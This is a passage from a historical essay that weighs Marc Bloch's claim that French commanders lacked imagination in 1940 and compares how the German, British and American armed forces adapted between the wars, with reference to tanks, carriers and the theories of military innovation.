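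Bloch also explicitly blames "lack of imagination", but in that passage he means that French staff officers could not put themselves in the place of other people, such as the troops who had to carry out their orders. He proposed rotating officers between headquarters and the front. This complaint is narrower than the charge of failing to foresee tank warfare, and better supported, since he had worked in both places.

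### The methodical battle

French headquarters worked slowly partly by design. After 1918 French officers developed a way of fighting that they called *bataille conduite*, usually translated as "methodical battle". Its best-known historian is Robert Doughty, an American army officer who published *The Seeds of Disaster* in 1985. According to History of War's review of the book, the French expected any future conflict to resemble the later stages of the First World War.

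In those battles, machine guns and artillery had killed enormous numbers of attackers. *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (1974), an earlier article by Doughty, gives the usual French estimate that an attacker needed three times as much infantry as the defender, six times as much artillery and fifteen times as much ammunition. Nobody could assemble such a force quickly, so French officers wanted to avoid improvised battles between armies that met on the move.

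In a methodical attack, the infantry and its supporting tanks advanced behind artillery fire to a line the staff had marked on the map, perhaps a kilometre or two ahead. They stopped there to reorganise before going on to the next. After four or five kilometres, they waited for the guns to move up. In defence, the army held a continuous front. If the enemy broke in, senior commanders sent reserves to seal the gap, then gathered enough artillery to counterattack.

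The method depended on senior commanders receiving reports and issuing orders before the battle had moved on. Suppose a general needed 24 hours to receive a report, make a decision and get reserves into position. If the enemy advanced five kilometres a day, as attackers often did in 1918, the reserves could dig in a little farther back. But two days after crossing the river Meuse in May 1940, the leading German tanks were about 64 kilometres inside France, an average of 32 kilometres a day. Reserves sent to stop them would arrive after the tanks had already passed.

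Better communications would have shortened the delay, but the French spent only 0.15 per cent of the budget on them, according to Small Wars Journal. A review of Ernest May's *Strange Victory* in The New York Review of Books says that when circumstances changed, French officers could not get new orders because there was no radio link between Gamelin and the front.

French officers knew in principle that war was getting faster, and the army's 1936 manual acknowledged it. But Doughty points out that the introduction to the 1937 edition still called the doctrine that victorious commanders had settled after 1918 "the authorized guide". After Germany defeated Poland, the operations bureau of the French high command concluded that French tactics needed no change. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Bloch's argument, because the officers responsible for tactics had just seen how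 fast war had become.

### De Gaulle's professional army

In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed a very different army in *Vers l'armée de métier* ("Towards the professional army"). He wanted 100,000 volunteers in six armoured divisions, each combining tanks, infantry and artillery, plus a light armoured division to scout and a brigade of heavy tanks to attack fortifications. This force would be ready to fight immediately, outside France if necessary, while the rest of the army mobilised.

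Other officers had already proposed large tank units. General Estienne, the founder of the French tank force, called for an early form of armoured division in 1922, and General Doumenc made a similar proposal in 1927. The high command ignored Estienne and put tanks under the infantry. De Gaulle attracted far more attention, but the debate over his proposal was mostly about whether its soldiers should be professionals.

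French republicans believed in the "nation in arms", an army of citizens who would defend their own soil. They distrusted professional soldiers, who might overthrow the republic or drag it into a foreign war. Between 1921 and 1928, France cut conscripts' service from three years to one. De Gaulle was now proposing to give the most powerful weapons to an elite and suggesting that France might want to strike first.

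Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, said after the war that the idea of large armoured units had tempted him, but that he was "a resolute adversary" of a professional army. Édouard Daladier, a long-serving war minister, gave much the same explanation. Another war minister, General Maurin, asked how anyone could think of attacking after France had spent billions on a fortified barrier. According to Doughty, every war minister between 1932 and May 1940 attacked the plan.

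The generals also opposed it, sometimes for good reasons. Marie-Eugène Debeney argued that a separate professional corps would take the best men and much of the money from the army that had to fight the rest of the war. He predicted a brilliant first communiqué, then silence, and after a few days "a useless S.O.S." Émile Allehaut, who strongly favoured mechanisation, thought it pointless to build the system on an institution that French politics would not allow.

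Doughty concludes that de Gaulle made armoured divisions politically harder to obtain by linking them to a professional army. If so, the politicians understood the proposal and rejected it because of what it might do to the republic. Blum and Daladier had an obvious reason to claim in hindsight that they had seen the value of tanks, but Blum had publicly objected to a professional army in 1934. The high command is harder to excuse. In 1935 it announced that only it could define doctrine, and from then on officers who wrote about war did little more than repeat the official view.

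Elizabeth Kier, in *Imagining War* (1997, reissued 2017), attributes the French army's defensive doctrine to its culture. When civilians reduced conscript service to a year, Kier argues, officers saw no alternative to a defensive doctrine because they believed that men with so little training could defend but not attack. An army with a different culture might have drawn a different conclusion from the same law.

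Doughty's evidence suggests that this belief was widespread. General Chauvineau, a leading advocate of the defensive, thought that soldiers for an immediate offensive would need at least four years' service. De Gaulle largely agreed about conscripts, which is why he wanted professionals. His parliamentary ally, Paul Reynaud, said that giving tanks to short-service men would be like putting "torpedo boats in the hands of neophytes". Hardly anyone on either side of the debate seems to have argued for an armoured striking force made up largely of conscripts. Germany, which reintroduced conscription only in 1935, had such a force by 1940.

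French officers could picture a fast armoured attack, but not their own conscripts carrying it out. This was a failure of imagination, though not quite the one Bloch described. Their doubt about the conscripts was not absolute, since General Maxime Weygand, who opposed de Gaulle's plan, had converted a cavalry division into a light mechanised one.

### Tanks, aircraft and the Maginot Line

In December 2025 Alan Allport, a historian at Syracuse University, argued in *Foreign Policy* that the popular story that France lost because it hid behind a wall and ignored new technology has little to do with what happened. His article, *U.S. Strategists Keep Getting France's Defeat Wrong*, was a reply to a New York Times editorial about the American armed forces.

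The numbers support him on tanks and, with a large reservation, on aircraft.

| Measure in May 1940 | France | Germany | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks in the west, lower French count | 2,431 | 2,439 | Doughty |
| Tanks in the west, higher French count | 3,254 | 2,439 | Correll |
| Combat aircraft | 4,360 | 3,270 | Correll |
| Average sorties per fighter unit per day, as reported | 0.9 | 4.0 | Correll |

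The two French tank totals probably differ because the historians count different classes of vehicle. On either count, France had about as many tanks as Germany, or more. The best French tanks, the Somua S35 and the heavy Char B1, had a better reputation than the main German models. But in most French tanks the commander also had to load and fire the gun, and many tanks had no radio, so crews found it hard to react quickly or fight as a group.

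The French also spread their tanks out. Germany put its tanks into ten armoured divisions and used most of those together. France had three light mechanised divisions and three armoured divisions, the first formed only in October 1939. It divided these and 27 separate tank battalions among its eight armies.

Only about a quarter of the French aircraft, or roughly 1,100, were in operational units on the Western Front. Those units also flew much less often. Requests for air support went slowly up and down a long chain of command, partly because French generals, like those of many armies, regarded aircraft as support for the infantry. In 1939 Gamelin said there was "no such thing as a battle of the air". France bought too many aircraft to be called blind to technology, but Allport's argument is weaker on how the French used them.

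The Maginot Line, a chain of concrete forts along the German border, is an even more popular symbol of French blindness. France built most of it between 1930 and 1937. According to the extract in Syracuse University's *Allport Article on Persistent Myths about France's Maginot Line* (2025), nobody expected it to defeat an invasion by itself. It was meant to divert a German attack away from French industry and into Belgium, where French armies could fight on a narrower front outside France. It also let a fairly small garrison hold a long border while France mobilised.

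By that standard the line succeeded. The Germans never took it by frontal assault, and some garrisons held out until early July, after the armistice. It cost less than modernising the French fleet. Doughty, by contrast, wrote in 1974 of a "Maginot Line Complex", a delusion that fortifications would protect the country or at least give it time. Some ministers did talk this way, as Maurin's remarks show. But Gamelin planned to send his best troops well beyond the forts, and that plan did France more harm than the forts did.

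Other recent work questions whether the French suffered from a single state of mind. In *The Maginot Line*, a review of a new history by Kevin Passmore, Varley (2025) reports Passmore's argument that the line's problems came from political and military disagreements, not from national defeatism.

### The forest that was supposed to be impassable

Belgium is flat in the north and centre, but the Ardennes in the south-east is a region of wooded hills, steep valleys and winding roads. On the French side, the river Meuse runs past the town of Sedan. In 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain told a Senate committee that the Ardennes was impenetrable provided the army made special arrangements there. The French expected the forest and the river to slow an attacker, so they put some of their weakest units behind them.

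At least one senior general examined what would happen if this was wrong. In 1938 André-Gaston Prételat, who was due to command the Second Army in that sector, ran a map exercise in which the Germans attacked through the Ardennes. He reportedly estimated that they would reach the Meuse in about 60 hours and concluded that the French could not hold. His colleagues accused him of pessimism, but his estimate proved correct to within about three hours. He drew up improvements to the frontier defences in April 1939, but hardly any work had started when war broke out.

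The exercise proves that the idea had reached senior commanders, but not that the evidence for it was overwhelming. Armies run many exercises, and people remember this one because its prediction came true. Prételat also opposed going to war with Germany, which may have made it easier for others to treat his result as pessimism. But his superiors had a specific estimate and time to act on it, and they could have reinforced the sector without believing that an attack there was likely.

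German experts, too, disagreed about how quickly an attacking force could cross the Ardennes. A German map exercise suggested nine days. Heinz Guderian, the tank general who led the main attack, thought he could do it in four, and he reached Sedan on the third. The French also expected the Germans to wait at the Meuse for their heavy artillery, as did many experienced German officers. Instead, the Germans used dive bombers and crossed on 13 May.

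Gamelin's wider expectation, that the main attack would come through central Belgium, matched the first three German plans, from October 1939 to January 1940. Then some of these plans fell into Belgian hands by accident. This apparently confirmed Gamelin's view, but it also helped persuade the Germans to change the plan. They moved the main attack to the Ardennes, which made the French evidence out of date, and kept a strong secondary attack in the north as a decoy.

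The Harvard historian Ernest May put intelligence at the centre of *Strange Victory* (2000). According to the University of Sydney's summary, *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, he thought the main Allied error was misunderstanding Germany's intentions. The French collected plenty of reports but had no staff system for analysing them, sharing them and testing plans against them. The reports also varied in quality. In October 1939, French air force intelligence passed on a prediction that communists would replace Hitler's government the following spring.

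The Germans connected intelligence work and planning better than the French did. In the war games that tested the new plan, an intelligence officer, Ulrich Liss, played the Allied commander. He had studied French habits and responded slowly to the attack in the Ardennes, as he expected the French to do. May's argument is about organisation, but it gives imagination a practical meaning, which is having someone whose job is to think like the enemy commander. Liss did this for the German planners by playing Gamelin, and the French planners had no equivalent.

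Even after the attack began, the French had a chance to correct their mistake. On 11 May reconnaissance aircraft reported large armoured forces moving through the Ardennes with bridging equipment. The commander of the north-eastern front ordered the bombers to give Sedan priority over Belgium, but the local commander ignored him and sent two-thirds of the air support to Belgium. The front commander's order does not fit the claim that nobody could conceive of the attack. The local commander's decision is consistent with that claim, although it was also a simple failure of command.

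The attack in the north made the reports harder to interpret. Like the signs of Japanese war preparations before Pearl Harbor, a heavy German advance into Belgium fit either possibility, but the French thought it confirmed the attack they expected.

### The reserves in Belgium

Shuster (2023) argues in *Trying Not to Lose It* that Gamelin had largely lost the campaign before it began, because he planned against a single German course of action. The Allies expected a long war and meant to stay on the defensive for about two years, building up their strength before trying to defeat Germany. In the meantime, Gamelin wanted as many Allied divisions as possible in order to match the German numbers, and he could add the Belgian and Dutch armies only by sending troops to join them.

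Gamelin kept extending the planned advance. In September 1939 he proposed to advance to the river Escaut and keep much of the Seventh Army, a strong and mobile force, in reserve near Reims. In November he chose a line on the river Dyle, farther east, and added the Seventh Army to the northern end. In March 1940 he extended that army's advance to Breda in the Netherlands.

In The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?*, the French officer Louis-Guilhem Larchet argues that Gamelin broke his own doctrine. The methodical battle depended on reserves to seal a breach, and Gamelin had sent his into Belgium. Larchet points out that their camp at Mourmelon was only about 100 kilometres from Sedan.

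In December 1939 General Alphonse Georges, Gamelin's deputy, warned him in writing that the German move in the north might be a diversion, and that if the real attack came in the centre, the army might lack the means to counterattack. His note described the coming disaster fairly exactly. After the war Gamelin defended his arrangements by asking how he could have known where the Germans would attack, but that uncertainty was a strong reason to keep a reserve.

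Where the Germans attacked as the French expected, the French did rather well. From 12 to 14 May, near Hannut in Belgium, General Prioux's cavalry corps held up two German armoured divisions in the first great tank battle of the war. The French then fell back, and on 14 and 15 May the First Army's infantry and artillery stopped the same divisions at Gembloux. They relied mainly on prepared positions and concentrated gunfire, much as French doctrine recommended. The troops had to withdraw soon afterwards because the Germans had broken through to the south.

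The reviewer of May's book in The New York Review of Books points out that Prioux and the First Army had some of France's best soldiers, and that many of the German tanks they met were small, weak models. A success there does not prove that the army could have beaten the main German force. It still counts against Bloch's argument, because it suggests that to stop an armoured division the French needed good troops in a prepared position at the right place, rather than a wholly new idea of war.

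Some historians therefore place almost no blame on the doctrine. In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* (2000), Douglas Porch rejects Kier's explanation and says that France and Britain failed to carry out their doctrines effectively. A text by the French Ministry of Defence also denies that the doctrine of 1939 was responsible for the disaster. These accounts excuse the doctrine too much, because commanders at Sedan did try to follow it and events moved too fast for them.

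On the evening of 13 May, the French corps commander at Sedan gave the 55th Infantry Division two tank battalions and two infantry regiments to drive the Germans back across the river. The Germans had infantry on the French bank but no tanks yet. The French waited for orders and for units slowed by crowds of retreating soldiers, and did not attack until about half past seven the next morning, when German tanks had just begun to cross. The French had reserves nearby and knew where the enemy was, so neither Gamelin's plan nor poor intelligence fully explains the lost night, which was the kind of delay Bloch complained of.

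### German luck and improvisation

The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995), doubts that Germany had a master plan for a new kind of war. Most of the German army walked and used horses to pull its guns and supplies. Its leaders had expected a long war, and they gambled on the Ardennes because they had no other promising way to win quickly. The attack could easily have failed on the road, where some 41,000 vehicles squeezed on to a few routes through the forest. Correll quotes Frieser's remark that the Allies had "a unique opportunity on a silver platter" to bomb the resulting traffic jams.

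Not all German generals were thinking in terms of a new kind of war either. Franz Halder, the chief of the general staff, at first ridiculed the plan to attack through the Ardennes. On 17 May Guderian's superior, Ewald von Kleist, ordered him to stop because he was moving too fast, and removed him from command. Another general soon restored him. Guderian claimed in his memoirs that he had received no orders about what to do after crossing the Meuse, and that he made every decision himself until he reached the coast.

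This weakens Bloch's contrast between German intellect and French incomprehension. If some of the most powerful German officers were also alarmed by the speed of the advance, a lack of imagination among senior generals cannot by itself explain which side lost. The more important difference seems to have been further down the chain of command. German officers had learned, partly from their army's study of the First World War, to act without waiting for permission, whereas French officers would usually have had to ask for it. Guderian could therefore succeed even though his superiors hesitated.

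May also stresses chance, arguing that the French might have won if they had anticipated the attack through the Ardennes. His reviewer replies that this depends on a long chain of favourable "ifs". Even with better intelligence, France would still have had slow communications, poor supplies and the same generals. It would also have had no strategic reserve, unless Gamelin had used the intelligence to keep one. The reviewer thinks luck mattered, but that French habits gave the Germans more chances to benefit from it.

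Bloch went further and traced the defeat to French society as a whole, including its schools, trade unions and middle class. In the 2014 Trinity College Dublin lecture *Marc Bloch and the Strange Defeat*, the historian John Horne objects that a close military result does not need so many deep causes to explain it. If Germany had defeated Britain as well, he says, people could have made many of the same accusations against the British. He also places Bloch's book in a tradition of writing after a defeat, when people look for faults to confess and reforms to make. Bloch wrote without access to the archives, within weeks of a catastrophe he had lived through.

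### What survives of Bloch's claim

Bloch's claim is too strong as an account of what French leaders could conceive. Estienne, Doumenc and de Gaulle had proposed large tank forces, Prételat had worked out an attack through the Ardennes, and Georges had warned that Belgium might be a diversion. Georges was Gamelin's deputy and Prételat sat on the war council, so these ideas had reached the people who could act on them. Gamelin gave them too little weight. He had some evidence for his own view, especially before February 1940, but that does not excuse keeping so little in reserve in case he was wrong. His decision about the reserves is closer to a failure to act on a known risk than to a failure of imagination.

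Bloch is much more convincing about tempo. French officers had read about faster operations in their own manual and had seen them in Poland, but they had not worked out what would happen to their own headquarters when reports arrived a day late. Before 1914 the airman Georges Bellenger had accused French staffs of having only a "verbal conviction" about air combat, a description that also fits their successors' views on speed. This failure helps explain why a local breakthrough became a national defeat within days, though not why the Germans got across the Meuse at Sedan.

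"Incapable" also seems to be the wrong word, because the French army changed its methods during the campaign. By early June Weygand, who had replaced Gamelin on 19 May, had given up the continuous line on the Somme and Aisne. He put his troops in villages and woods, with guns ready to fire in every direction at tanks that drove past, an approach close to what Bloch recommended. When the Germans attacked on 5 June, many of these positions held out stubbornly, and in places the attackers lost heavily. But France had already lost most of its best divisions in the north, and Weygand had too few troops to stop the Germans.

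## Why some armed forces adapted between the wars

The French army changed its methods too late, but other armed forces, working from much the same facts, had made comparable changes in peacetime. The military historian Williamson Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, points out that almost every important way of fighting in the Second World War had appeared in some early form by November 1918. His examples include strategic bombing, carrier warfare and combined attacks by tanks, infantry and artillery.

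Britain pioneered both the tank and the aircraft carrier, but by 1940 Germany had better armoured divisions and the US Navy put far more aircraft on each carrier. A lack of information probably does not explain differences this large, since all three countries had fought in the First World War.

### Seeckt's committees and the Kirke Committee

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and abolished its General Staff. General Hans von Seeckt ran the office that quietly took over the staff's work, and at the end of 1919 he began setting up 57 committees to study the war. He wanted short reports, written while memories were fresh, on four questions:

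1. What situations arose in the war that nobody had considered beforehand?
2. How well did the army's pre-war views deal with them?
3. What new guidelines had come from using new weapons?
4. Which problems raised by the war still had no solution?

In the first question, officers were asked to list their own failures of imagination. The timing was good because many could probably still remember what they had expected in 1914.

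The committees' subjects ranged from river crossings and flame-throwers to military justice and the weather service, and seven committees dealt with leadership. According to Fandom, a host of volunteer-written wikis, more than 500 officers were taking part by mid-1920, including those in a parallel programme started by the air service. If that is right, the studies occupied one officer for every eight the treaty would let the army keep.

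Seeckt also had the army try out its ideas. After an early exercise with motor vehicles in the Harz mountains, he wrote in January 1922 that much about their tactical use was still unclear, and he ordered every staff to study the report on the exercise. Germany could not legally own tanks, so soldiers drove cars covered in plywood instead. In 1932 two generals, Werner von Fritsch and Ludwig Beck, personally rewrote the army's main manual. They soon became the army's commander-in-chief and chief of staff.

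The Germans studied tactics closely but paid almost no attention to strategy. Murray writes that they repeated virtually every strategic mistake of the First World War in the Second, and that their supply and intelligence services could not support a war outside central Europe. Officers can be very imaginative about the subject they have been told to study and still overlook a closely related one.

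Britain's best-known study came much later. In 1932 the War Office asked a committee of generals under Sir Walter Kirke what the army should learn from the war and whether its manuals and training reflected those lessons. One of Kirke's working papers, listed in King's Collections as *Lessons of the war on the Western Front, 1915-1916* (1932), consists of 45 pages from the official history, with sections on readiness, tactics, organisation and equipment, administration, and training. The official historians had not yet published their volumes on 1918, the year of the most successful British attacks. The committee reported in October 1932, and the next head of the army gave his officers only an edited version with the criticism toned down.

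In *Doctrine and Organization in the British Army, 1919–1932*, David French (2001) finds that the British army revised its doctrine continuously in the 1920s. He disagrees with the argument, often based on these dates, that the army ignored the war for 14 years. Skinner, in *Transformation of the German Reichsheer*, claims that Germany was the only major combatant to study the war's tactical lessons thoroughly and systematically. The two claims are compatible, since an army can keep improving its manuals without ever asking what it had failed to consider.

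Studying the last war well is not enough to make an army adapt either. Murray credits General Pershing's American headquarters with the only other major effort to learn from the First World War, which gave the US Army sound regulations in the early 1920s. But the army had little money, promoted officers without regard to talent and scattered its troops in tiny garrisons, so it held no large manoeuvres until 1940 and had to learn much about fighting in battle.

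The German army had stronger reasons than the British army to examine itself. It had lost the war, and it was small and faced France and Poland. The British Cabinet decided in August 1919 that its armed forces should assume there would be no great war for ten years, and the British army went back to policing the empire. The French War Ministry estimated that Britain spent more than three times as much on defence as Germany in 1928, so money alone does not explain the contrast.

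### Britain's mechanised force of 1927

In the 1920s the most famous writing on tanks came from two Britons, J. F. C. Fuller, a serving officer, and Basil Liddell Hart, a journalist and former officer. The British Army was also early to test a mechanised force. Hansard (1927) records that the war secretary, Sir Laming Worthington-Evans, told Parliament in April 1927 that an experimental force would come under the command of Colonel Collins at Tidworth on 1 May. *Experiments* (1927), a report in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, lists its units as a tank battalion, an armoured car company, artillery, engineers, signallers and an infantry battalion with 36 machine guns. The whole force travelled in vehicles.

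Fuller was offered command of the force but, according to the Royal Armoured Corps' *The Creation of the RAC*, turned it down because he thought he would have too little support and too many other duties. The force still easily outmanoeuvred traditional units in large exercises on Salisbury Plain. The American secretary of war, Dwight Davis, watched and ordered a similar experiment at home.

In November 1928 Worthington-Evans announced that the force's units would disperse. He said the force had "fulfilled its purpose" and that two new mechanised groups would extend the experiment (Hansard, 1928). The trials did continue. An all-tank brigade exercised in 1931, and the army later made it permanent. Some historians still treat the 1928 decision as the moment Britain wasted its lead.

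Alaric Searle argues in *The Great Doctrine Disaster* that British thinking about armour was coherent and innovative until 1935. In his account, the army then derailed it by suppressing a new manual, *Tank Training*, and by putting the cavalry into tanks instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps, whose officers had spent years learning to use them.

In another article, Searle argues that cavalrymen were less opposed to the technology than to the social consequences of abolishing the cavalry, which suggests that their resistance was not mainly a failure to imagine war without horses. They loved equestrian sports and the life that went with them, especially in India. The army compromised by giving them vehicles and keeping the old regiments, which delayed the creation of a balanced armoured force. *Military innovation in peacetime* (Murray and Millett, 2012) quotes the observation that armed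 forces are "societies built around and upon the prevailing weapons systems", which explains why the change caused such bitterness.

Percy Hobart, a tank officer who went to Egypt in 1938 to form a mechanised division, wrote to his wife that his cavalry officers travelled six miles to play polo three days a week and were too tired by evening to do much else. He found them charming but "so easily satisfied with an excuse if things aren't right". Hobart was hardly impartial about the cavalry, but his complaint was about effort and habits, and his officers had the vehicles and someone eager to teach them.

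In Germany the tank's main advocate, Heinz Guderian, also met disbelief. After one experiment with tanks, the future field marshal Gerd von Rundstedt told him it was "all nonsense". But the German staff encouraged junior officers to speak their minds, and Guderian's ideas suited what the army already taught about attacking quickly. He was a major when he took up the subject in 1926, and in 1935 he commanded one of the first armoured divisions. Fuller, who wrote *Generalship: Its Diseases and Their Cure*, eventually broke with the British army, partly because it disliked intellectual soldiers and partly because he was so abrasive.

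### American and British aircraft carriers

The Royal Navy ended the First World War well ahead of every other navy in carriers. In 1918 its aircraft flew from a ship to bomb a German airship base, and it had already sent the Americans the design of its first purpose-built carrier. But on 1 April 1918 the government merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force (RAF), and the navy did not regain full control of its aircraft until 1939.

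*Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (Van Tol, 1997) attributes much of Britain's later weakness in carrier aviation to the transfer of naval aviators to the RAF. The officers who had experimented with naval air attack now belonged to a service where promotion depended on believing in strategic bombing. Aircraft for the fleet came out of the RAF's limited supply, so the RAF opposed giving carriers room for more. The navy also could not afford to replace its four early carriers, which it had designed before anyone understood what such ships needed. Their small capacity shaped the navy's tactics and its orders for new aircraft.

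The US Navy had no operational carrier in the early 1920s, so it used war games to experiment. At the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, officers commanded miniature fleets under rules based on what airmen said their machines could do. The college's president, Admiral William Sims, wanted the games to test ideas to the point of failure. Some of the cleverest students told Harris Laning, who ran the tactics department, that they believed there were better methods than the ones he taught, and he let them look for those methods.

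The games showed that a carrier delivers its force in a single pulse, when its aircraft arrive together, whereas battleships fire shells in a steady stream. A side that loses a battleship can redirect the fire of the rest, but a damaged carrier may be unable to launch any aircraft in return. The side that strikes first with more aircraft therefore has an enormous advantage.

If one attacking aircraft in ten scores a hit and three hits disable a carrier, a carrier that launches 14 aircraft can expect 1.4 hits, which will probably leave its opponent able to strike back. A carrier that launches 48 can expect nearly five hits and may prevent a counterattack. In a war game late in 1923, one side sent 200 aircraft at once and damaged all the enemy's carriers and a battleship. The players concluded that enemy carriers should be the first target.

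Captain Joseph Reeves, who had supervised the games of 1924–25, then went to sea with the experimental carrier *Langley*. He pressed his crews to launch and land aircraft faster. They put up crash barriers to protect parked aircraft, kept more planes on deck and worked out how to use arresting cables. Within a year the *Langley* could operate 48 aircraft in simulated combat instead of 14.

By the early 1930s, the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* carried far more aircraft than British carriers. Murray says they carried more than five times as many, but that can only be true of the smallest British ships, since the *Glorious* had room for about 48.

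The navy also tried these ideas in its Fleet Problems, annual exercises in which one part of the fleet fought another. In January 1929, during Fleet Problem IX, the *Saratoga* left the main force and launched a surprise attack on the Panama Canal. The attack only partly succeeded, because umpires ruled that the defenders later sank the carrier. But senior officers discussed it afterwards, and their commander said that as they learned more about carriers they would come to accept Reeves's plan for a fast force built around a carrier. The umpires often taught at Newport and took the results back to the next year's games.

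Most American naval officers still expected battleships to decide a war. Van Tol finds it puzzling that Newport has no record of games with large groups of carriers in the 1930s, even though Reeves commanded the whole fleet by the middle of the decade. In an exercise early in that decade, the attacking side successfully raided the fleet at Pearl Harbor, but the navy did not retain the lesson. Japan surprised it there in 1941, even though it had adapted better than any other navy of the period.

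British sailors had plenty of ideas, including the attack on Taranto. According to Hone and Friedman's *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, three British innovations made the modern carrier possible just after the Second World War: the angled deck, the steam catapult and an optical landing aid. By then the Royal Navy had its own aircraft again and several years of battle experience.

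The British fleet did show some failure of imagination between the wars. Most of its officers liked aircraft but were confident that the job of aircraft was to find the enemy, bring about a battle and spot for the guns. Van Tol thinks their picture of this role was so clear that it left little room to question it.

### What Posen, Rosen, and Murray and Millett predict

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) assumes that armed forces left to themselves rarely innovate, because change disrupts careers and routines. Politicians leave the military alone in safe times but intervene when a threat grows, often with the help of a maverick officer who can supply the technical knowledge they lack.

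Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that mavericks have little influence, and that peacetime innovation depends on respected senior officers who create a new path to promotion. Young officers can then specialise in a new way of fighting without ruining their careers. The process is slow because it is complete only when those young officers reach high rank.

*Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), a comparative study edited by Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, emphasises honest exercises, a specific military problem to solve and an institutional culture that takes the study of war seriously.

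| Theory | German and British study of the war | American and British carriers | Britain's mechanised force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posen | Germany does more because it is in more danger, and civilians push the generals | Little changes until war looks likely | Work slows in the safe 1920s and speeds up after 1933 |
| Rosen | The army that promotes people for new skills changes more | The US Navy pulls ahead once flyers can reach high command | Work stalls unless tank officers can rise |
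| Murray and Millett | Germany learns more because it tests its ideas against likely enemies | The US Navy pulls ahead by rehearsing a war with Japan | Work stalls in an army with no clear enemy and little respect for study |

Posen is right that danger made Germany study harder, but civilians did not push Seeckt. Hitler did not later redesign the army either. According to *Blitzkrieg From the Ground Up*, he demanded rapid expansion but had little influence on how the forces trained. The United States developed its carriers in a quiet decade, although Congress helped. Britain's tank policy went wrong after 1935, as the threat was growing.

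Posen's strongest example is Britain's air defence. Fear of bombing led Neville Chamberlain's government to prioritise fighters, largely against the RAF's advice. But Hugh Dowding, the officer who built the system, had run RAF research since the early 1930s and had already funded the first radar experiments.

Rosen's theory fits the carriers extremely well, but they are not an independent test of it, because Rosen used the American carriers to develop it. Admiral William Moffett ran the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933. He and his political allies helped secure a law that only aviators could command carriers. Some fairly senior officers, including the future admiral William Halsey, then went to flying school. Ambitious officers in the British navy, by contrast, had better ways to reach the top than aviation.

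The German army is a less clear example of adaptation through a separate career path. Guderian rose quickly, but many successful commanders of armoured divisions came from other branches. Erwin Rommel was an infantryman until the end of 1939 and was leading an armoured division in France by May 1940. The army seems to have taught so many officers the same approach to fighting that it hardly needed a separate path for armoured officers.

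Murray and Millett's emphasis on having a specific problem to solve is persuasive for the Pacific. Chester Nimitz, who later commanded the Pacific Fleet, worked out in a 1923 thesis at Newport that a fleet heading west against Japan would have to refuel at sea or capture bases on the way. This encouraged the Marines to work on landing under fire, which most other armed forces thought impossible after the disaster at Gallipoli in 1915. By contrast, American bomber officers planned against a generic enemy and modeled the industries they would have to destroy on the US economy.

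The distance across the Pacific helped the Americans adapt because it forced officers to find an answer that their existing ships could not provide. They knew so little about Japanese naval aviation that they usually gave the "Japanese" side in their war games the same aircraft as their own. France had a very specific enemy but prepared badly for it. To the French army, the methodical battle already seemed to be an answer.

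Culture is the hardest part of the theory to test, since historians can easily decide that a culture was healthy because the army won. A fairer test is whether an exercise or review could affect senior officers' plans even when they disliked the result. The Newport war games did, as did the German army's harsh review of its own victory in Poland. But in France, Prételat's map exercise on the Ardennes changed almost nothing.

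### Whether imagination came first

The countries with the earliest and boldest ideas about tanks adapted less well than others, which is evidence against imagination as the main cause. The United States and Britain both had the idea of carrier strikes early. Between 1915 and 1917 an American officer, Henry Mustin, was describing carrier aircraft as a force for striking ships and land targets, and the British had bombed from a carrier before the war ended. The Americans then went further because they controlled their own aircraft and could keep testing.

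Exercises also gave people new ideas. Nobody at Newport seems to have thought of carrier attacks as pulses before playing the games, and Reeves could not have learned how quickly a crew could clear a deck just by being open-minded. Budgets mattered because learning through experiment took money. The 1921 games suggested that ships would have to resupply at sea, but for most of the period the US Navy could not afford to work out how.

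Imagination was still partly a cause of adaptation. It took imagination to write Seeckt's first question, and Moffett would not have spent 12 years protecting flyers' careers if he had thought aircraft had little military value. No promotion rule would have stopped Lanning from telling his students to use the approved methods. Imagination seems to have mattered most in the few people who decided what others could try. Most officers developed it later, after they had learned something from an exercise or a career in the new field had become respectable.

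### Whether the winners were lucky

All these theories judge armed forces by how they performed in the Second World War, which is an unfair test because chance affects the outcome of wars. The German attack in 1940 might have failed because of a traffic jam in the Ardennes, and historians would then have to explain why Seeckt's committees had produced such a reckless army. Murray himself warns that historians who work back from a famous victory tend to leave out the accidents and the choices that could have been made differently.

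Luck helped the American carrier program too. The navy finished the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* as carriers only because the Washington naval treaty of 1922 prevented it from completing them as battlecruisers. Their huge decks turned out to suit Reeves's methods. In 1927 a navy board recommended buying five much smaller carriers. The navy built one, the *Ranger*, and found it unsatisfactory. If it had built all five, it might have been stuck with the wrong ships, as the British were.

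Defenders of these comparisons can reply that much of the evidence dates from before the war, so it does not depend on who won. The *Langley* went from 14 aircraft to 48 before the Battle of Midway, and the French high command decided in 1935 that only it could define doctrine. An institution that tests its ideas and considers the results has prepared well even if it then loses.

The reply is good, but hindsight still affects which measures people choose. Aircraft per ship seems the obvious measure because the great carrier battles took place in the open Pacific. In the late 1930s the British expected to fight in the Mediterranean, within range of land-based bombers, so they gave their new carriers armoured flight decks and accepted that each would hold fewer aircraft. In January 1941 German dive bombers hit one of these ships, the *Illustrious*, at least six times near Malta, and it reached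 harbour under its own power.

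## Hindsight, exaggerated fears and the record of forecasts

Most of the cases so far were found by starting with a disaster or a neglected invention and looking back for the people who should have seen it coming. Choosing cases this way favours the conclusion that institutions imagine too little, because it leaves out dangers that never arrived. Officials who ignored such dangers rarely face an inquiry, and few people remember the ministries that prepared for them.

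### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists who ran the experiment on cars that would not start, had earlier measured how much knowing an outcome distorts judgement. He published the results in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced this research.

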